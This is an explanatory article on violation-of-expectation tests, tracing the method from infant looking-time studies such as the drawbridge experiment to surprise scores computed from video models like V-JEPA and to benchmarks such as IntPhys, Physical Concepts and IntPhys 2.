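# Testing what AI models expect of the world by showing them impossible events

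## What surprise tests are and where they come from

A violation-of-expectation test compares how an infant, an animal or a computer model reacts to two events that are alike except that one is impossible. The subject passes if it shows more surprise at the impossible event. Developmental psychologists developed the method in the 1980s for infants too young to speak or to search for hidden things, and computer scientists have used it on neural networks since the late 2010s.

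A psychologist shows babies two versions of an event in which a ball rolls behind a screen. In one version the ball comes out on the far side, and in the other it never does, although nothing behind the screen could have stopped it. The psychologist times how long each baby looks before turning away. If the babies look longer, on average, when the ball fails to come out, the psychologist concludes that they expected to see it again.

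Researchers can't time a video model's gaze, so they need another measure of surprise. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, ran tests of this kind on V-JEPA, a model from Meta that learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos. One part of V-JEPA, the encoder, turns video into a representation, which is a list of numbers that stands for what the video contains. Quanta Magazine's *How One AI Model Creates a Physical Intuition of Its Environment* gives the example of line drawings of cylinders, which an encoder can reduce to each cylinder's height, width, orientation and position. A second part, the predictor, uses the representation of the frames so far (the context) to predict the representation of the next frames, rather than their pixels. The encoder then processes the actual frames,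 and the researchers measure the distance between the predicted and observed representations. They take this distance, called the prediction error, as the model's surprise, and it rises when the ball fails to reappear. The term "surprise" here doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

A system's world model is what it has learned about how situations change, which it uses to predict what comes next. Some world models also take an action as input, so they can predict what will happen if, say, a robot arm moves left. This makes it possible to use a planner, a procedure that tries out sequences of actions in the world model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. Meta's researchers did this with V-JEPA 2, a successor to V-JEPA. According to Quanta Magazine, they trained a new predictor on about 60 hours of robot data and used the result to plan a robot's next action. The planner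 relies on the world model's predictions, so errors in them carry over into its plans. If the world model predicts that balls pass through walls, the planner may well choose an action that works only if they do. It would therefore be useful to know what a world model predicts before it is used to control anything, and a surprise test seems like an easy way to find out. Psychologists have been arguing for forty years about how much such tests can establish when the subjects are babies.

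### The drawbridge experiment

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that young infants do not try to recover a toy hidden under a cloth. He concluded that before about nine months, infants do not think of hidden objects as existing. Later psychologists suspected that young infants fail because they are bad at sequences of actions, such as lifting a cloth and then grasping a toy. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman wanted a test that did not require infants to use their hands (*Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, 1985).

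They started from habituation. Infants look less and less at something they see repeatedly, and look longer again when something new replaces it. Each of 21 infants, on average five months and twelve days old, sat on a parent's lap facing a wooden screen hinged to the floor of a small stage. The screen swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, with nothing behind it. A trial ended when the infant, having looked for at least four seconds, looked away for two, or after 120 seconds in any case. The swinging went on, trial after trial, until the infant's looking over three consecutive trials had dropped to half of what it was at the start or less, which took about seven trials. (Many later studies show a fixed number of trials instead, and psychologists then speak of familiarisation.)

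Then the experimenters stood a yellow box behind the screen and alternated two test events, showing each three times. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and went back down. In the impossible event, the screen rotated the full 180 degrees, through the space where the box stood, and revealed the box intact when it returned. A one-way mirror and a second, identical stage produced the illusion. The parents wore glasses that blocked their view, and the observers who timed the infants' looking could not see the stage.

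The design is good because the impossible event is the more familiar one. It repeats the 180-degree swing that the infant has already grown tired of, while the possible event contains a new, shorter movement. An infant who just likes novelty should therefore look longer at the possible event. The infants looked longer at the impossible one, and the difference was large for so small a group (F(1,83) = 13.66, p = 0.0004, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about four times in ten thousand).

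To check whether infants simply enjoy watching a full 180-degree swing more than a partial one, Baillargeon and colleagues showed the same two movements to 22 other infants with the box off to one side, where it obstructed nothing. These infants showed no overall preference (F(1,88) = 0.67, p = 0.42). However, those who saw the full swing first did look longer at it on the first pair of trials. The researchers also analysed the two groups separately, and finding a preference in only one group is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two.

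They concluded that infants expect the box to go on existing behind the screen and expect a solid screen to stop when it reaches a solid box. An infant who lacked either expectation would have no reason to find the event odd.

### What infants turned out to expect

*Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) repeated the experiment with younger infants. The four-and-a-half-month-olds showed the effect, but among the three-and-a-half-month-olds, only those who habituated quickly did.

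Other researchers used the same logic to test other physical principles. In a test of solidity that Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe, a ball travels towards a wall behind a screen. The screen then lifts to show the ball resting either on the near side of the wall or on the far side, as if it had gone through, and infants look longer at the second outcome. The experiment comes from *Origins of knowledge* (Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues, 1992), which found that early reasoning about objects is consistent with solidity and continuity (objects do not jump from place to place) but not with gravity or inertia. *Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994) found the same split for objects moving out of sight. Six-month-old infants inferred a connected and unobstructed path but did not yet expect the motion to be smooth.

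Infants' expectations about support seem to develop in stages. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), a long conceptual review of the method, describes a 1993 experiment in which a gloved hand let go of a box either on a platform or in mid-air beside it, and the box stayed put both times. Infants of four and a half months looked longer at the floating box. By about six and a half months, infants expect a box to be stable if at least half of its underside rests on something. This rule is wrong, and because surprise depends on what infants expect, they can be surprised by events that are physically possible: at seven and a half months, they were surprised when a box stayed balanced on a narrow support under the middle third of its base.

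The reverse mistake, showing no surprise at an impossible event, is also common and has more than one cause. Infants react at three and a half months when a tall object disappears behind a short screen, but not until about seven and a half months when it disappears into a short container, and not until fourteen months with a short tube. Margoni and colleagues think the younger infants already know that objects keep their size but have not learned to take in height when they watch something go into a container. Infants who do not register a feature cannot be surprised when it changes. The same ambiguity will arise with a neural network whose representation leaves out the feature the test depends on.

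### The dispute over looking time

Most critics of the method accept that the infants looked longer but dispute the reason. The alternative they favour most combines preferences for familiarity and novelty. Infants tend to prefer a familiar thing while they are still taking it in, and switch to a new one once they have finished. In a 1982 study that Margoni and colleagues cite, infants of three and a half months preferred the familiar of two objects after ten seconds with it and the new one after thirty. In the drawbridge experiment, infants who had not quite finished taking in the 180-degree swing would keep watching it during the test, where it was the impossible event.

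Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling tested this in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?* (2000) by varying what infants saw beforehand. They habituated 36 infants to one of three events: the full swing with no block, the shorter swing up to a block, or the full swing apparently through a block. Every infant then saw all three, plus a short swing with no block. Looking times depended on what was new or familiar to each infant, and the researchers concluded that novelty and familiarity were enough to explain the results.

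Defenders have several replies, some better than others. One is that the full swing was just as familiar to the infants who saw the box at the side of the stage. Another comes from the 1987 experiment, where the three-and-a-half-month-olds who habituated fast showed the effect and those who never habituated looked equally at both events. The familiarity account predicts the opposite. Some experiments also have no familiarisation at all, including the one with the floating box, where the effect went away when the hand kept hold of the box.

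Given how such arguments usually go wrong, the most convincing control would probably keep the test events the same and change only what the infant knows.

In an experiment with toy rabbits, infants of five and a half months watched a tall rabbit and a short rabbit pass, in separate events, behind a screen with a window in its upper half. Neither rabbit appeared in the window. The infants looked longer at the event with the tall rabbit, which should have been visible there, than at the one with the short rabbit, which was too low to be seen. Other infants, who had first seen two tall rabbits standing on either side of the screen, looked equally at the two events, presumably because a second rabbit could explain why none appeared in the window. A preference for novel or familiar sights does not easily explain this difference.

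Individual controls of this kind leave open how large and how general the effect is. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants between three and twelve months old, some about objects and some about people and other agents. For each study they computed two differences:

- looking at the unexpected event minus looking at the expected event, which is the surprise effect;
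- looking at the expected event minus looking at the last familiarisation trial, which is a plain novelty effect, because the expected event is new to the eye but breaks no rule.

The surprise effect was about 2.1 seconds (0.29 standard deviations) and the novelty effect about 1.7 seconds (0.24). The two effects varied with different factors, which would not be expected if surprise were just a response to novelty. Full habituation increased the novelty effect but did not change the surprise effect. Only the surprise effect was smaller in older infants. Infants who habituated faster responded more strongly to novelty, but no more strongly to unexpected events.

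This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but also evidence that the effect is small, perhaps smaller than the estimate of 0.29. One standard check suggested that studies with weak results are missing from the literature, though another found no sign of this. One correction for the missing studies lowers the estimate to 0.17. A single experiment on twenty infants can easily miss or exaggerate an effect that small.

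Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, thinks psychologists should give up the method. People stare out of fear, desire or disgust as well as surprise, so a long look does not establish surprise, and even surprise would not establish any particular piece of knowledge. He also argues that the scenes contain far more features than anyone can control for, and he cites a 2006 simulation that reproduced drawbridge results, including odd order effects, using only activation and inhibition. Margoni and colleagues agree that longer looking proves nothing without controls, but reply that there are many alternative explanations only if one ignores how infants plausibly process a scene.

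Researchers can strengthen the inference from looking to surprise by measuring surprise in other ways. Stahl and Kibbe (2022) defend the method largely by arguing that different measures give consistent results. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, found that six-month-olds looked more at the people around them when someone had secretly swapped an object, a reaction that may distinguish a broken expectation from mere novelty. The evidence is mixed, however. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (2025) reports pupil measurements from infants of nine to ten months that barely differed from randomly shuffled data. According to the plan for *ManyBabies 5*, a large study of when infants prefer the new to the familiar, the causes of these preferences are poorly understood.

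Paulus's most interesting argument concerns older children. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, found that two-year-olds who have to search for an object fail to show the knowledge of solidity and support that infants seem to show by looking. Defenders of surprise tests usually reply that searching is harder. Margoni and colleagues argue that young infants can't keep a hidden object in mind and organise a sequence of actions at the same time. Paulus asks how anyone could ever refute the method if every failure on another task is blamed on that task being too demanding. Whoever is right about children, the gap matters for planners because an expectation can show up in a surprise test and still fail to guide action.

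### From surprise to expectation

Part of this dispute doesn't arise with a video model, because researchers define the model's surprise as its prediction error and so have no fear or disgust to rule out. They still have to infer from this error what the model expects, but for a model they can say exactly what that inference involves.

Suppose the two videos share their opening frames. The model makes one prediction from those frames, and the researcher compares it with two continuations. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the resulting score as

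$$S = E_{\text{impossible}} - E_{\text{possible}}$$

where each E is the average prediction error on one video. They count the pair as correct when S is positive. A positive S means that the prediction lay closer to the possible continuation than to the impossible one. So far this is arithmetic. The inference on which the whole method rests goes a step further: greater surprise at the impossible event shows that the model expected otherwise, because of what it has learned about balls, walls or gravity.

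The size of S is less informative than one might hope. Margoni and colleagues warn that infant tests give only a yes-or-no result, and that twice the difference in looking time does not mean twice the surprise. Researchers avoid this problem with models by counting correct pairs, which ignores the size of the difference within each pair.

The inference holds only if the score responds to the violation itself. An impossible event may occupy a small patch of the picture for a fraction of a second. Xu and Cai point out that an average over the whole video can hide the error in that patch, or come out positive because of errors elsewhere.

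The two events must also differ only in whether they are possible, which is hard to arrange. A crude predictor that always predicts that the next frames will look like the last one can pass some tests without having learned anything about objects. Suppose a ball pops into existence on an empty stage in one video, and the stage stays empty in the other. The predictor predicts an empty stage for both, so the impossible event gives the larger error and the predictor passes. It fails with the ball that rolls behind the screen. The ball is out of sight in the last frame before the outcome, so the predictor predicts an empty scene, and the impossible version, in which the ball never comes out, gives the smaller error. No single pair of videos can rule out passing in this way, because an impossible event must look different from a possible one in some way to be detectable. The box beside the drawbridge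 was one answer to this problem. Tests for models need their own answer, built into the scenes.

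## Building matched possible and impossible scenes

In one video, a ball rolls straight down a clear path. In another, the ball suddenly veers off as if it had hit something, though nothing is in its way. A model may give the second video a higher surprise score only because a swerve is harder to predict than a straight line, whatever else is in the scene, so passing this one pair is weak evidence that the model recognizes the swerve as impossible.

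The usual remedy is to show the same two paths again in a setting that swaps which one is possible. If a brick lies in the ball's way, the ball should veer off, and rolling straight on becomes impossible. Two paths in two settings make a set of four videos, two possible and two impossible. The ball and brick example comes from *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a fixed collection of test items with rules for scoring them) from Meta.

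### What the set of four rules out

A model's surprise score could be only the sum of two parts, one for the path and one for the setting. For example, a swerve might add 5 points, a straight line 3, and a brick 2, perhaps because the brick clutters the picture. These numbers are invented, but any others would work as well.

| | No brick | Brick in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls straight on | 3 + 0 = 3 (possible) | 3 + 2 = 5 (impossible) |
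| Ball veers off | 5 + 0 = 5 (impossible) | 5 + 2 = 7 (possible) |

Without the brick, the impossible video scores 5 and the possible one scores 3, so the model gets this pair right. With the brick, the impossible video still scores 5 but the possible one scores 7, so the model gets this pair wrong. Its pairwise accuracy is 50%, which is what guessing would give on average.

To see that this always happens, write the score as

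$$s(\text{path}, \text{setting}) = a(\text{path}) + b(\text{setting})$$

and subtract the possible video's score from the impossible video's score in each setting:

$$S_{\text{no brick}} = a(\text{veer}) - a(\text{straight})$$

$$S_{\text{brick}} = a(\text{straight}) - a(\text{veer}) = -S_{\text{no brick}}$$

The part for the setting cancels within each pair, leaving the difference between the paths, which has opposite signs in the two pairs. The model therefore gets one pair right and the other wrong in every set of four, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. (If both paths are equally hard for the model, both pairs are ties, and the tester has to count each tie as half.) Pairing the videos by path instead of by setting gives the same accuracy, because then the part for the path cancels and the part for the setting has opposite signs.

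A model can do better than 50% only if its score depends on the combination of path and setting. Suppose the model above also adds 4 points whenever the ball goes through a brick or swerves for no reason. The impossible videos now score 9 each, against 3 and 7 for the possible ones, and the model gets both pairs right. If it adds only 1 point, the impossible video with the brick scores 6, which is less than 7, and the model gets that pair wrong even though it has some expectation about bricks. So a set of four can also miss a weak expectation when the model strongly prefers one of the paths.

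Passing still doesn't prove that the model has learned about solid objects. A ball overlapping a brick is an odd picture, and a model could predict it poorly for that reason alone. The subtraction doesn't remove this effect, because it also depends on the combination of path and setting.

### Making impossible films out of possible ones

Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, had already introduced the set of four for the original IntPhys benchmark, with videos matched more closely than those of the ball and the brick. One or two objects stand on a stage. A screen rises until it hides them completely, then comes down to reveal one or two objects. Combining the two beginnings with the two endings gives four videos. The number of objects stays the same in the two possible videos (1→1 and 2→2) and changes in the two impossible ones (1→2 and 2→1).

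Each beginning and each ending occurs once in a possible film and once in an impossible film, so the two possible films together contain exactly the same frames as the two impossible ones, in a different order. Rating each frame separately and adding up the ratings therefore gives both pairs the same total, whatever the rating method.

Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, went further with Physical Concepts, DeepMind's set of test videos. They make each impossible film by cutting between two possible films at a frame the two share, so every two neighbouring frames in it also occur next to each other in a possible film. In one set, the first possible film shows a ball rolling behind one pillar, coming out, and passing behind a second. The other shows the two pillars and no ball. The two films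 look the same while the ball is behind a pillar, so the researchers can cut between them there without a visible jump. In one of the resulting impossible films, the ball goes behind the first pillar and comes out from behind the second without crossing the gap. In the other, a ball crosses the gap but is never seen rolling up to the first pillar or away from the second.

A crude predictor that always predicts the next frame will look like the last one can't distinguish the possible scenes from the impossible ones. Its error depends only on pairs of neighbouring frames, and both groups contain the same pairs, so its total error is the same for each. To do better, a model has to retain information from before the join, such as the fact that a ball went behind the pillar.

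Splicing works only for violations that can be made by joining two possible films. Piloto and colleagues say that they chose their physical principles partly for this reason. Splicing can't show a ball rolling through a brick, because no possible film contains a frame with the ball halfway into the brick. If the contact is visible, that one frame may be enough to reveal that the video is impossible. Most of these benchmarks therefore hide the critical moment behind an occluder. Jassim, Holubar and colleagues (2023) say they used occluders in *GRASP* so that a model would have to use the whole history of the video rather than a single frame.

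When a screen hides part of the scene, a model can take another shortcut by comparing only what is visible before and after. Riochet and colleagues therefore made some films with two violations that undo each other, in which an object disappears and then reappears by the end. People seem to use the shortcut too. When the violations happened behind a screen, the human raters of IntPhys tended to make more mistakes on films with moving objects, presumably because some of them only checked that the number of objects was the same at the start and end.

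### Scoring a set of four

Researchers score these videos by several rules, and the same percentage can be good under one and bad under another.

The most common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of matched pairs in which the impossible video gets the higher surprise score. A model that guesses gets 50%. Riochet and colleagues and Piloto and colleagues use a similar measure. They add up the scores of the two possible videos in a set and of the two impossible ones, then compare the totals. Guessing again gives 50%. The model from the table gets a tie here (3 + 7 against 5 + 5), so its result depends on how the rule treats ties. Piloto and colleagues count a set as correct only if the impossible total is greater. The formula in IntPhys counts an error only if the possible videos look less plausible in total, so, taken literally, a model that gives every video the same score makes no errors.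 A tester should check for this before believing a very good result.

Single-video classification is harder because the model has to judge each video without its partner. It either answers yes or no or gives a score that the tester compares across the whole benchmark. IntPhys uses scores. Its "absolute" error is one minus the AUC, which is the probability that the model rates a random possible video as more plausible than a random impossible one. Chance is 50% here too. Some scenes are harder to predict than others, so a model's surprise score can easily be higher for a possible video of three tumbling objects than for an impossible video of one object standing still. This difference mostly cancels within a pair but not across the benchmark. Single-video judgement is still the fairer comparison with people, who usually rate one video at a time.

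Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, use the strictest rule. A set of four counts only if both possible videos look more plausible than both impossible ones:

$$\min(\text{plausibility of possible}) > \max(\text{plausibility of impossible})$$

Suppose the model ranks the two possible videos (P1 and P2) and the two impossible ones (I1 and I2) at random, without ties. It passes if both possible videos rank above both impossible ones. Six pairs are equally likely to take the top two places (P1P2, P1I1, P1I2, P2I1, P2I2 and I1I2), and only P1P2 passes, so the chance level is 1 in 6, or about 17%.

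A score of 40% would be below chance under pairwise accuracy but more than twice chance under the strict rule. A model that rates each video's plausibility by only adding a score for the path to a score for the setting gets zero under the strict rule. To pass, it would have to give the possible videos a higher total than the impossible ones, but its two totals are always equal.

However, a model can also fail the strict rule for reasons that have little to do with physics. Suppose that with the brick, the surprise scores are 9 for the impossible video and 7 for the possible one, and that without the brick they are 5 and 3. The model ranks both pairs correctly but fails the set, because the possible video with the brick (7) is more surprising than the impossible video without it (5). This may only be because bricks make a scene harder to predict. An intermediate rule would require only that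 the model rank both pairs correctly, which happens by chance in 6 of the 24 rankings, or 1 in 4.

Punzo and colleagues also describe a related rule from Minimal Video Pairs, a benchmark that pairs two similar videos with the same question but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so a model that always answers yes scores zero. It would score 50% if each answer counted separately.

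### Six benchmarks compared

IntPhys was the earliest benchmark covered in the survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), and its successors have borrowed a good deal from it. Nearly all of them use computer-generated scenes. The exception is InfLevel, which includes real videos filmed in an infant research laboratory. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) introduced it in *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI* (2022), co-written by Renée Baillargeon, who ran the drawbridge experiment. X-VoE, by Dai, Wang and colleagues (2023), adds scenes in which an apparently impossible event has a hidden explanation.

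| Benchmark | Principles or events tested | Test videos | What hides the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | object permanence, constant shape, continuity | synthetic; 3,600 for each principle | a screen, or nothing |
| Physical Concepts | continuity, persistence, solidity, unchanging properties, inertia in changes of direction | synthetic; 5,000 sets of four for each principle | pillars and screens |
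| InfLevel | continuity, solidity, gravity | filmed, with a second part from a simulator | covers, cups and tubes |
| GRASP | continuity, solidity, unchanging properties, gravity, support, collision, permanence, inertia | synthetic; 16 tests with 256 videos each | occluders in many tests |
| X-VoE | collision, blocking, permanence, continuity | synthetic; 1,000 pairs for each of 11 set-ups | a wall, sometimes with a window |
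| IntPhys 2 | permanence, immutability (objects keep their shape and structure), continuity, solidity | synthetic and photorealistic; 1,416 | a cup, a balloon, a cloth, a wall, or the camera looking away |

The same impossible event can fall under more than one principle. If a ball starts on one side of a barrier and turns up on the other, it may have passed through the barrier, which violates solidity, or jumped across, which violates continuity. Jassim and colleagues count some of their tests under more than one principle for this reason. A low "solidity" score on one benchmark and a high one on another may therefore reflect differences in the events shown rather than in how well models understand solid objects.

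X-VoE shows how easily a designer can mistake a possible scene for an impossible one. Two cubes fall behind a wall, and the wall lifts to reveal three. This is impossible only if the ground behind the wall was empty to begin with. In what Dai and colleagues call the hypothetical set-up, the wall is in place from the start, so a third cube may have been there all along, and a model is right to show no surprise. For most events they add an "explicative" version, in which the wall lifts at the end and reveals whether anything was behind it. A ball bouncing back from behind the wall is possible if there is a block there and impossible if there is none. A model that only predicts forwards can't use this information, because it comes after the bounce. Designers of simpler tests can avoid the mistake by showing the whole scene before hiding any of it.

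GRASP addresses a different problem, which is that a model, like an infant, may not perceive the feature the test depends on. It is designed for multimodal language models, which take in video and answer in text. The first-level questions are only about what is visible, such as an object's colour or the direction in which a ball rolls. A model that can't tell left from right in these videos will also fail the physics questions, but that failure is little evidence of what it understands about physics. At the second level, the model must say whether the events in a ten-second video are plausible, answering yes or no. The questions point to the relevant part of the video ("the final position of the ball") and tell the model to ignore the quality of the simulation. Jassim and colleagues count any answer that doesn't begin with yes or no as wrong, so a model can score well below 50% just by answering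 in the wrong format.

The benchmarks also differ in what a model may see beforehand. IntPhys comes with 15,000 training videos and Physical Concepts with 300,000, all showing possible events. A model trained on impossible events might come to expect them, or learn to spot how the designers faked them. The Physical Concepts training videos also leave out the events used in the test, whereas Dai and colleagues trained their own model on 100,000 scenes with the same structure as the X-VoE tests, minus the violations. Passing a test after training on such similar scenes is weaker evidence that the model has learned a general principle. Ai2 forbids any training on InfLevel, even training a small classifier on top of a frozen model, because the result would show what a model can learn from the test rather than what it already expects.

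Ai2 also warns that because these scenes are so tightly controlled, people could design simple tricks that score well on them. It recommends treating a low score as a sign of a basic failure, but interpreting a high score in light of how the model was built and trained. The same advice probably applies to the other benchmarks, provided the model can see the events and remember them for long enough.

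### IntPhys 2 and its human raters

Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2 because models had come close to a perfect score on the original. They also objected to its artificial-looking screens, which they partly blame for people's high error rates on IntPhys. Those rates ranged from 18% for objects that appeared or vanished in plain view to 47%, which is nearly chance, for broken paths behind a screen. In the new scenes, a cup rotates in front of an object, a hot air balloon drifts past, or the camera turns away and back. Looking away is the most natural kind of occlusion, and it also changes every pixel, so a model has to distinguish the camera's movement from movement in the scene. The occlusions tend to last longer than in earlier benchmarks, which makes the test partly one of short-term memory.

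The 1,416 videos fall into three parts:

- The debug set has 5 simple scenes and 60 videos. Each video exists in three versions that differ only in details such as the clouds, so that testers can check whether a model's answer changes when nothing relevant has.
- The main set has 253 scenes and 1,012 videos, graded from coloured spheres on a tiled floor to realistic objects in places like a parking garage.
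- The held-out set has 86 scenes and 344 videos, similar to the hardest ones in the main set and all with a moving camera. Meta published these videos without saying which are possible, so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

With 506 matched pairs in the main set and 172 in the held-out set, the benchmark is small for a synthetic one. The designers could have rendered far more videos, since the whole collection took an hour to produce, but they devised each type of scene by hand and thought that more videos would mostly be repeats. The small number of pairs makes the scores noisy. If the pairs behave like independent coin flips, a model that guesses will score between about 46% and 54% on the main set 95% of the time, and between about 42% and 58% on the held-out set. Differences of a few points between models, or between principles, may therefore be due to chance.

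People do much better. Bordes and colleagues had three people rate each video. The raters first watched ten videos and were told only that everything in them behaved normally. They then rated up to 96 others, in random order, from 1 (completely implausible) to 4 (very plausible). The majority verdict was right for 96.4% of the main set and 92.4% of the held-out set. The raters did best on vanishing objects, with at least 99% correct whether or not the camera moved. Their worst result was 90.4%, for objects that changed while the camera was moving.

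These figures somewhat overstate how well one person can judge one video. A majority of three is more reliable than a single rater. If the raters made their mistakes independently, individual accuracy of 89% would be enough for the majority to be right 96% of the time. Each rater also saw all four videos of a scene. Someone who has watched the ball roll past the brick in one video and bounce off it in another can compare them, which makes the task more like a pairwise test than the single-video test it appears to be.

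*A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories* (Dasgupta, Duan and colleagues, 2021) uses 25,000 simple pairs of scenes rather than sets of four. But each participant in its trials saw only one scene from any pair, so no rating could depend on comparing the two.

Still, neither effect seems large enough to explain why people get over 90% on videos where the models that Bordes and colleagues tested scored below 60% as of 2025. The ratings are also a way to check the test itself. In GRASP's human trial, participants couldn't see anything wrong in a test of inertia where a ball bounces off at the wrong angle. Jassim and colleagues marked that test so that others can leave it out.

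## Computing a surprise score from a video model

The tester has to give each video a single surprise score. For V-JEPA, Garrido and colleagues cut the video into short overlapping windows, measure the prediction error in each, and combine the errors into that score.

### The calculation for V-JEPA

A window is usually 16 frames long. Within it, the calculation has three steps:

1. From the first few frames, the context, the encoder and predictor produce a predicted representation of the remaining frames.
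2. A second encoder, the target encoder, processes the whole window, and the tester keeps only the part of its output that describes the remaining frames.
3. The tester subtracts each observed number from the matching predicted number, ignores the signs, and averages the differences.

The surprise for the window starting at frame t is therefore

$$S_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \left|\hat z_i - z_i\right|$$

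where ẑ is the predicted representation, z is the observed one, and D is how many numbers each contains. If the prediction is (0.2, 0.9, −0.4) and the observation is (0.1, 0.3, −0.2), the differences are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, and the surprise is 0.3. Real representations are much longer. V-JEPA divides a 16-frame window into 1,568 blocks, each 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and two frames deep, and produces a list of numbers for every block.

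The window then moves forward by two frames and the calculation starts again. In a video of 50 frames, the windows start at frames 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 33, which gives 17 errors. The video's surprise score is the mean or maximum of these errors.

The target encoder is left over from training. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the error on hidden blocks of video smaller. There is a useless way to make it zero, which is for the encoder to produce the same numbers for every video. To prevent this, the targets come from a separate copy of the encoder, which training never adjusts to make the predictions come out right. The copy only follows the encoder slowly. After each training step, its weights (the numbers that determine what a network computes) become

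$$\theta_{\text{target}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{target}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{encoder}}$$

where α starts at 0.998 and rises to 1. At the start, the copy moves 0.2% of the way towards the current encoder at each step. Neither encoder changes during the surprise test.

Because the target encoder also processes the context, its representation of the last frames can depend on what came before them. It may represent an empty stage differently after a ball has rolled across it than after nothing has happened. The test also differs from V-JEPA's training, in which the model fills in regions that are hidden for the whole clip and never has to predict a future that is missing entirely. Garrido and colleagues tried adding this kind of prediction to training by also hiding the last quarter of each clip, but the resulting model did slightly worse on IntPhys.

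### Context length and frame rate

V-JEPA carries nothing over from one window to the next, so the length of the window limits which impossible events can raise the surprise score. For IntPhys, Garrido and colleagues used 16 frames at 7.5 frames per second, or about two seconds. If a ball has been behind a screen for three seconds when the screen lifts, no window contains both the ball and the empty space where it should be, so the ball's absence can't raise the score.

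At a lower frame rate, the window covers more time. At the 5 frames per second used for GRASP, 16 frames cover 3.2 seconds. But fast movements then appear in fewer frames, and a collision may fall between two of them. Garrido and colleagues suspect that the frame rate is the main reason V-JEPA does poorly on collisions.

The tester also has to divide the window between context and prediction. Garrido and colleagues tried contexts of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 frames in a 16-frame window. Shorter contexts, and so longer predictions, worked better for most principles. The researchers suggest that it is easier to predict that a visible ball will still be there 14 frames later than to remember a ball that was visible only at the start of a long context.

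For their main results, Garrido and colleagues use whichever context length gave the highest accuracy for each principle on the test videos themselves. They defend this as a way to find out whether the model has the necessary information at all, and the benchmarks offer few spare videos for tuning. However, this choice raises the scores: a model that guesses on 60 pairs gets 50% on average, but the best of five independent attempts averages about 57%. They made the same choice for every model they tested, so comparing the models with each other is fairer than comparing them with 50%. They also report that V-JEPA loses only a little accuracy when the context is always two frames.

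On IntPhys, the researchers avoid choosing a single context length by computing the error with every context length for each starting frame and keeping the smallest. This lowers the errors caused by ordinary events that are hard to predict, such as a ball rolling into view, because a longer context may already include the ball's arrival. Presumably it can lower the error from an impossible event in the same way.

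### Mean or maximum

The mean and the maximum can disagree about which video is more surprising. Suppose each video has three windows, with these invented errors:

| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible video | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Impossible video | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

If the violation happens in the second window, the maximum surprise ranks the pair correctly, but the mean surprise does not, because the possible video is harder to predict before and after the event. The maximum can fail when something ordinary but unpredictable happens in the possible video, such as an object entering quickly, because the surprise in that window can be higher than in any window of the impossible video.

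In practice, the mean surprise works better for comparing matched pairs, while the maximum works better for judging single videos. Garrido and colleagues tested the largest V-JEPA on the IntPhys test set. It got fewer than 0.3% of pairs wrong for each principle with the mean, and between 4% and 13% with the maximum. When it judged videos one at a time, its error rate was 37–39% with the mean and 19–30% with the maximum.

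This is again because scenes differ in difficulty, which mostly cancels within a pair. In the object permanence videos, the mean error was about 0.008 higher for an impossible video than for its partner. Among the possible videos alone, the mean error had a standard deviation of 0.016, twice that gap, which is enough to hide the gap when comparing unrelated videos. The maximum error depends only on the worst window, where a violation has a larger effect. It averaged about 0.61 for impossible videos and 0.58 for possible ones, with a standard deviation of 0.024 among the possible ones.

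But the maximum isn't always better for single videos. When an object's path was broken behind a screen, the largest V-JEPA had an error of 44% with the maximum and 31% with the mean. A smaller V-JEPA did about equally badly with both.

To keep errors elsewhere in the picture out of the average, Xu and Cai measure the error only where the violation is visible.

### Pixels or representations

A tester can also compare predicted and observed pixels. Garrido and colleagues did this with VideoMAEv2. Like V-JEPA, it learns to fill in hidden parts of videos, but it predicts pixels, after each block is adjusted for brightness and contrast. The rest of the calculation is the same. VideoMAEv2 scored only slightly better than untrained networks, while V-JEPA got 98% of the IntPhys pairs right.

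One likely reason is that most of the error in predicted pixels is unrelated to the event. No model can predict exactly how leaves will flicker, and each wrong pixel adds to the error, while a small ball covers few pixels and so adds little. V-JEPA's training favours representations that leave out details it can't predict. But the two models were also trained on different videos, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting pixels.

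Leaving out details also means the surprise score can't reflect changes in them, just as an infant can't be surprised by a change in a feature it doesn't notice. A pixel comparison would at least detect a red ball turning blue behind a screen.

### Models that track objects

Before V-JEPA, researchers got their best results on surprise tests by building object representations into their models. *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2019) introduced ADEPT, which computes a probability for what it observes instead of measuring its distance from a single prediction.

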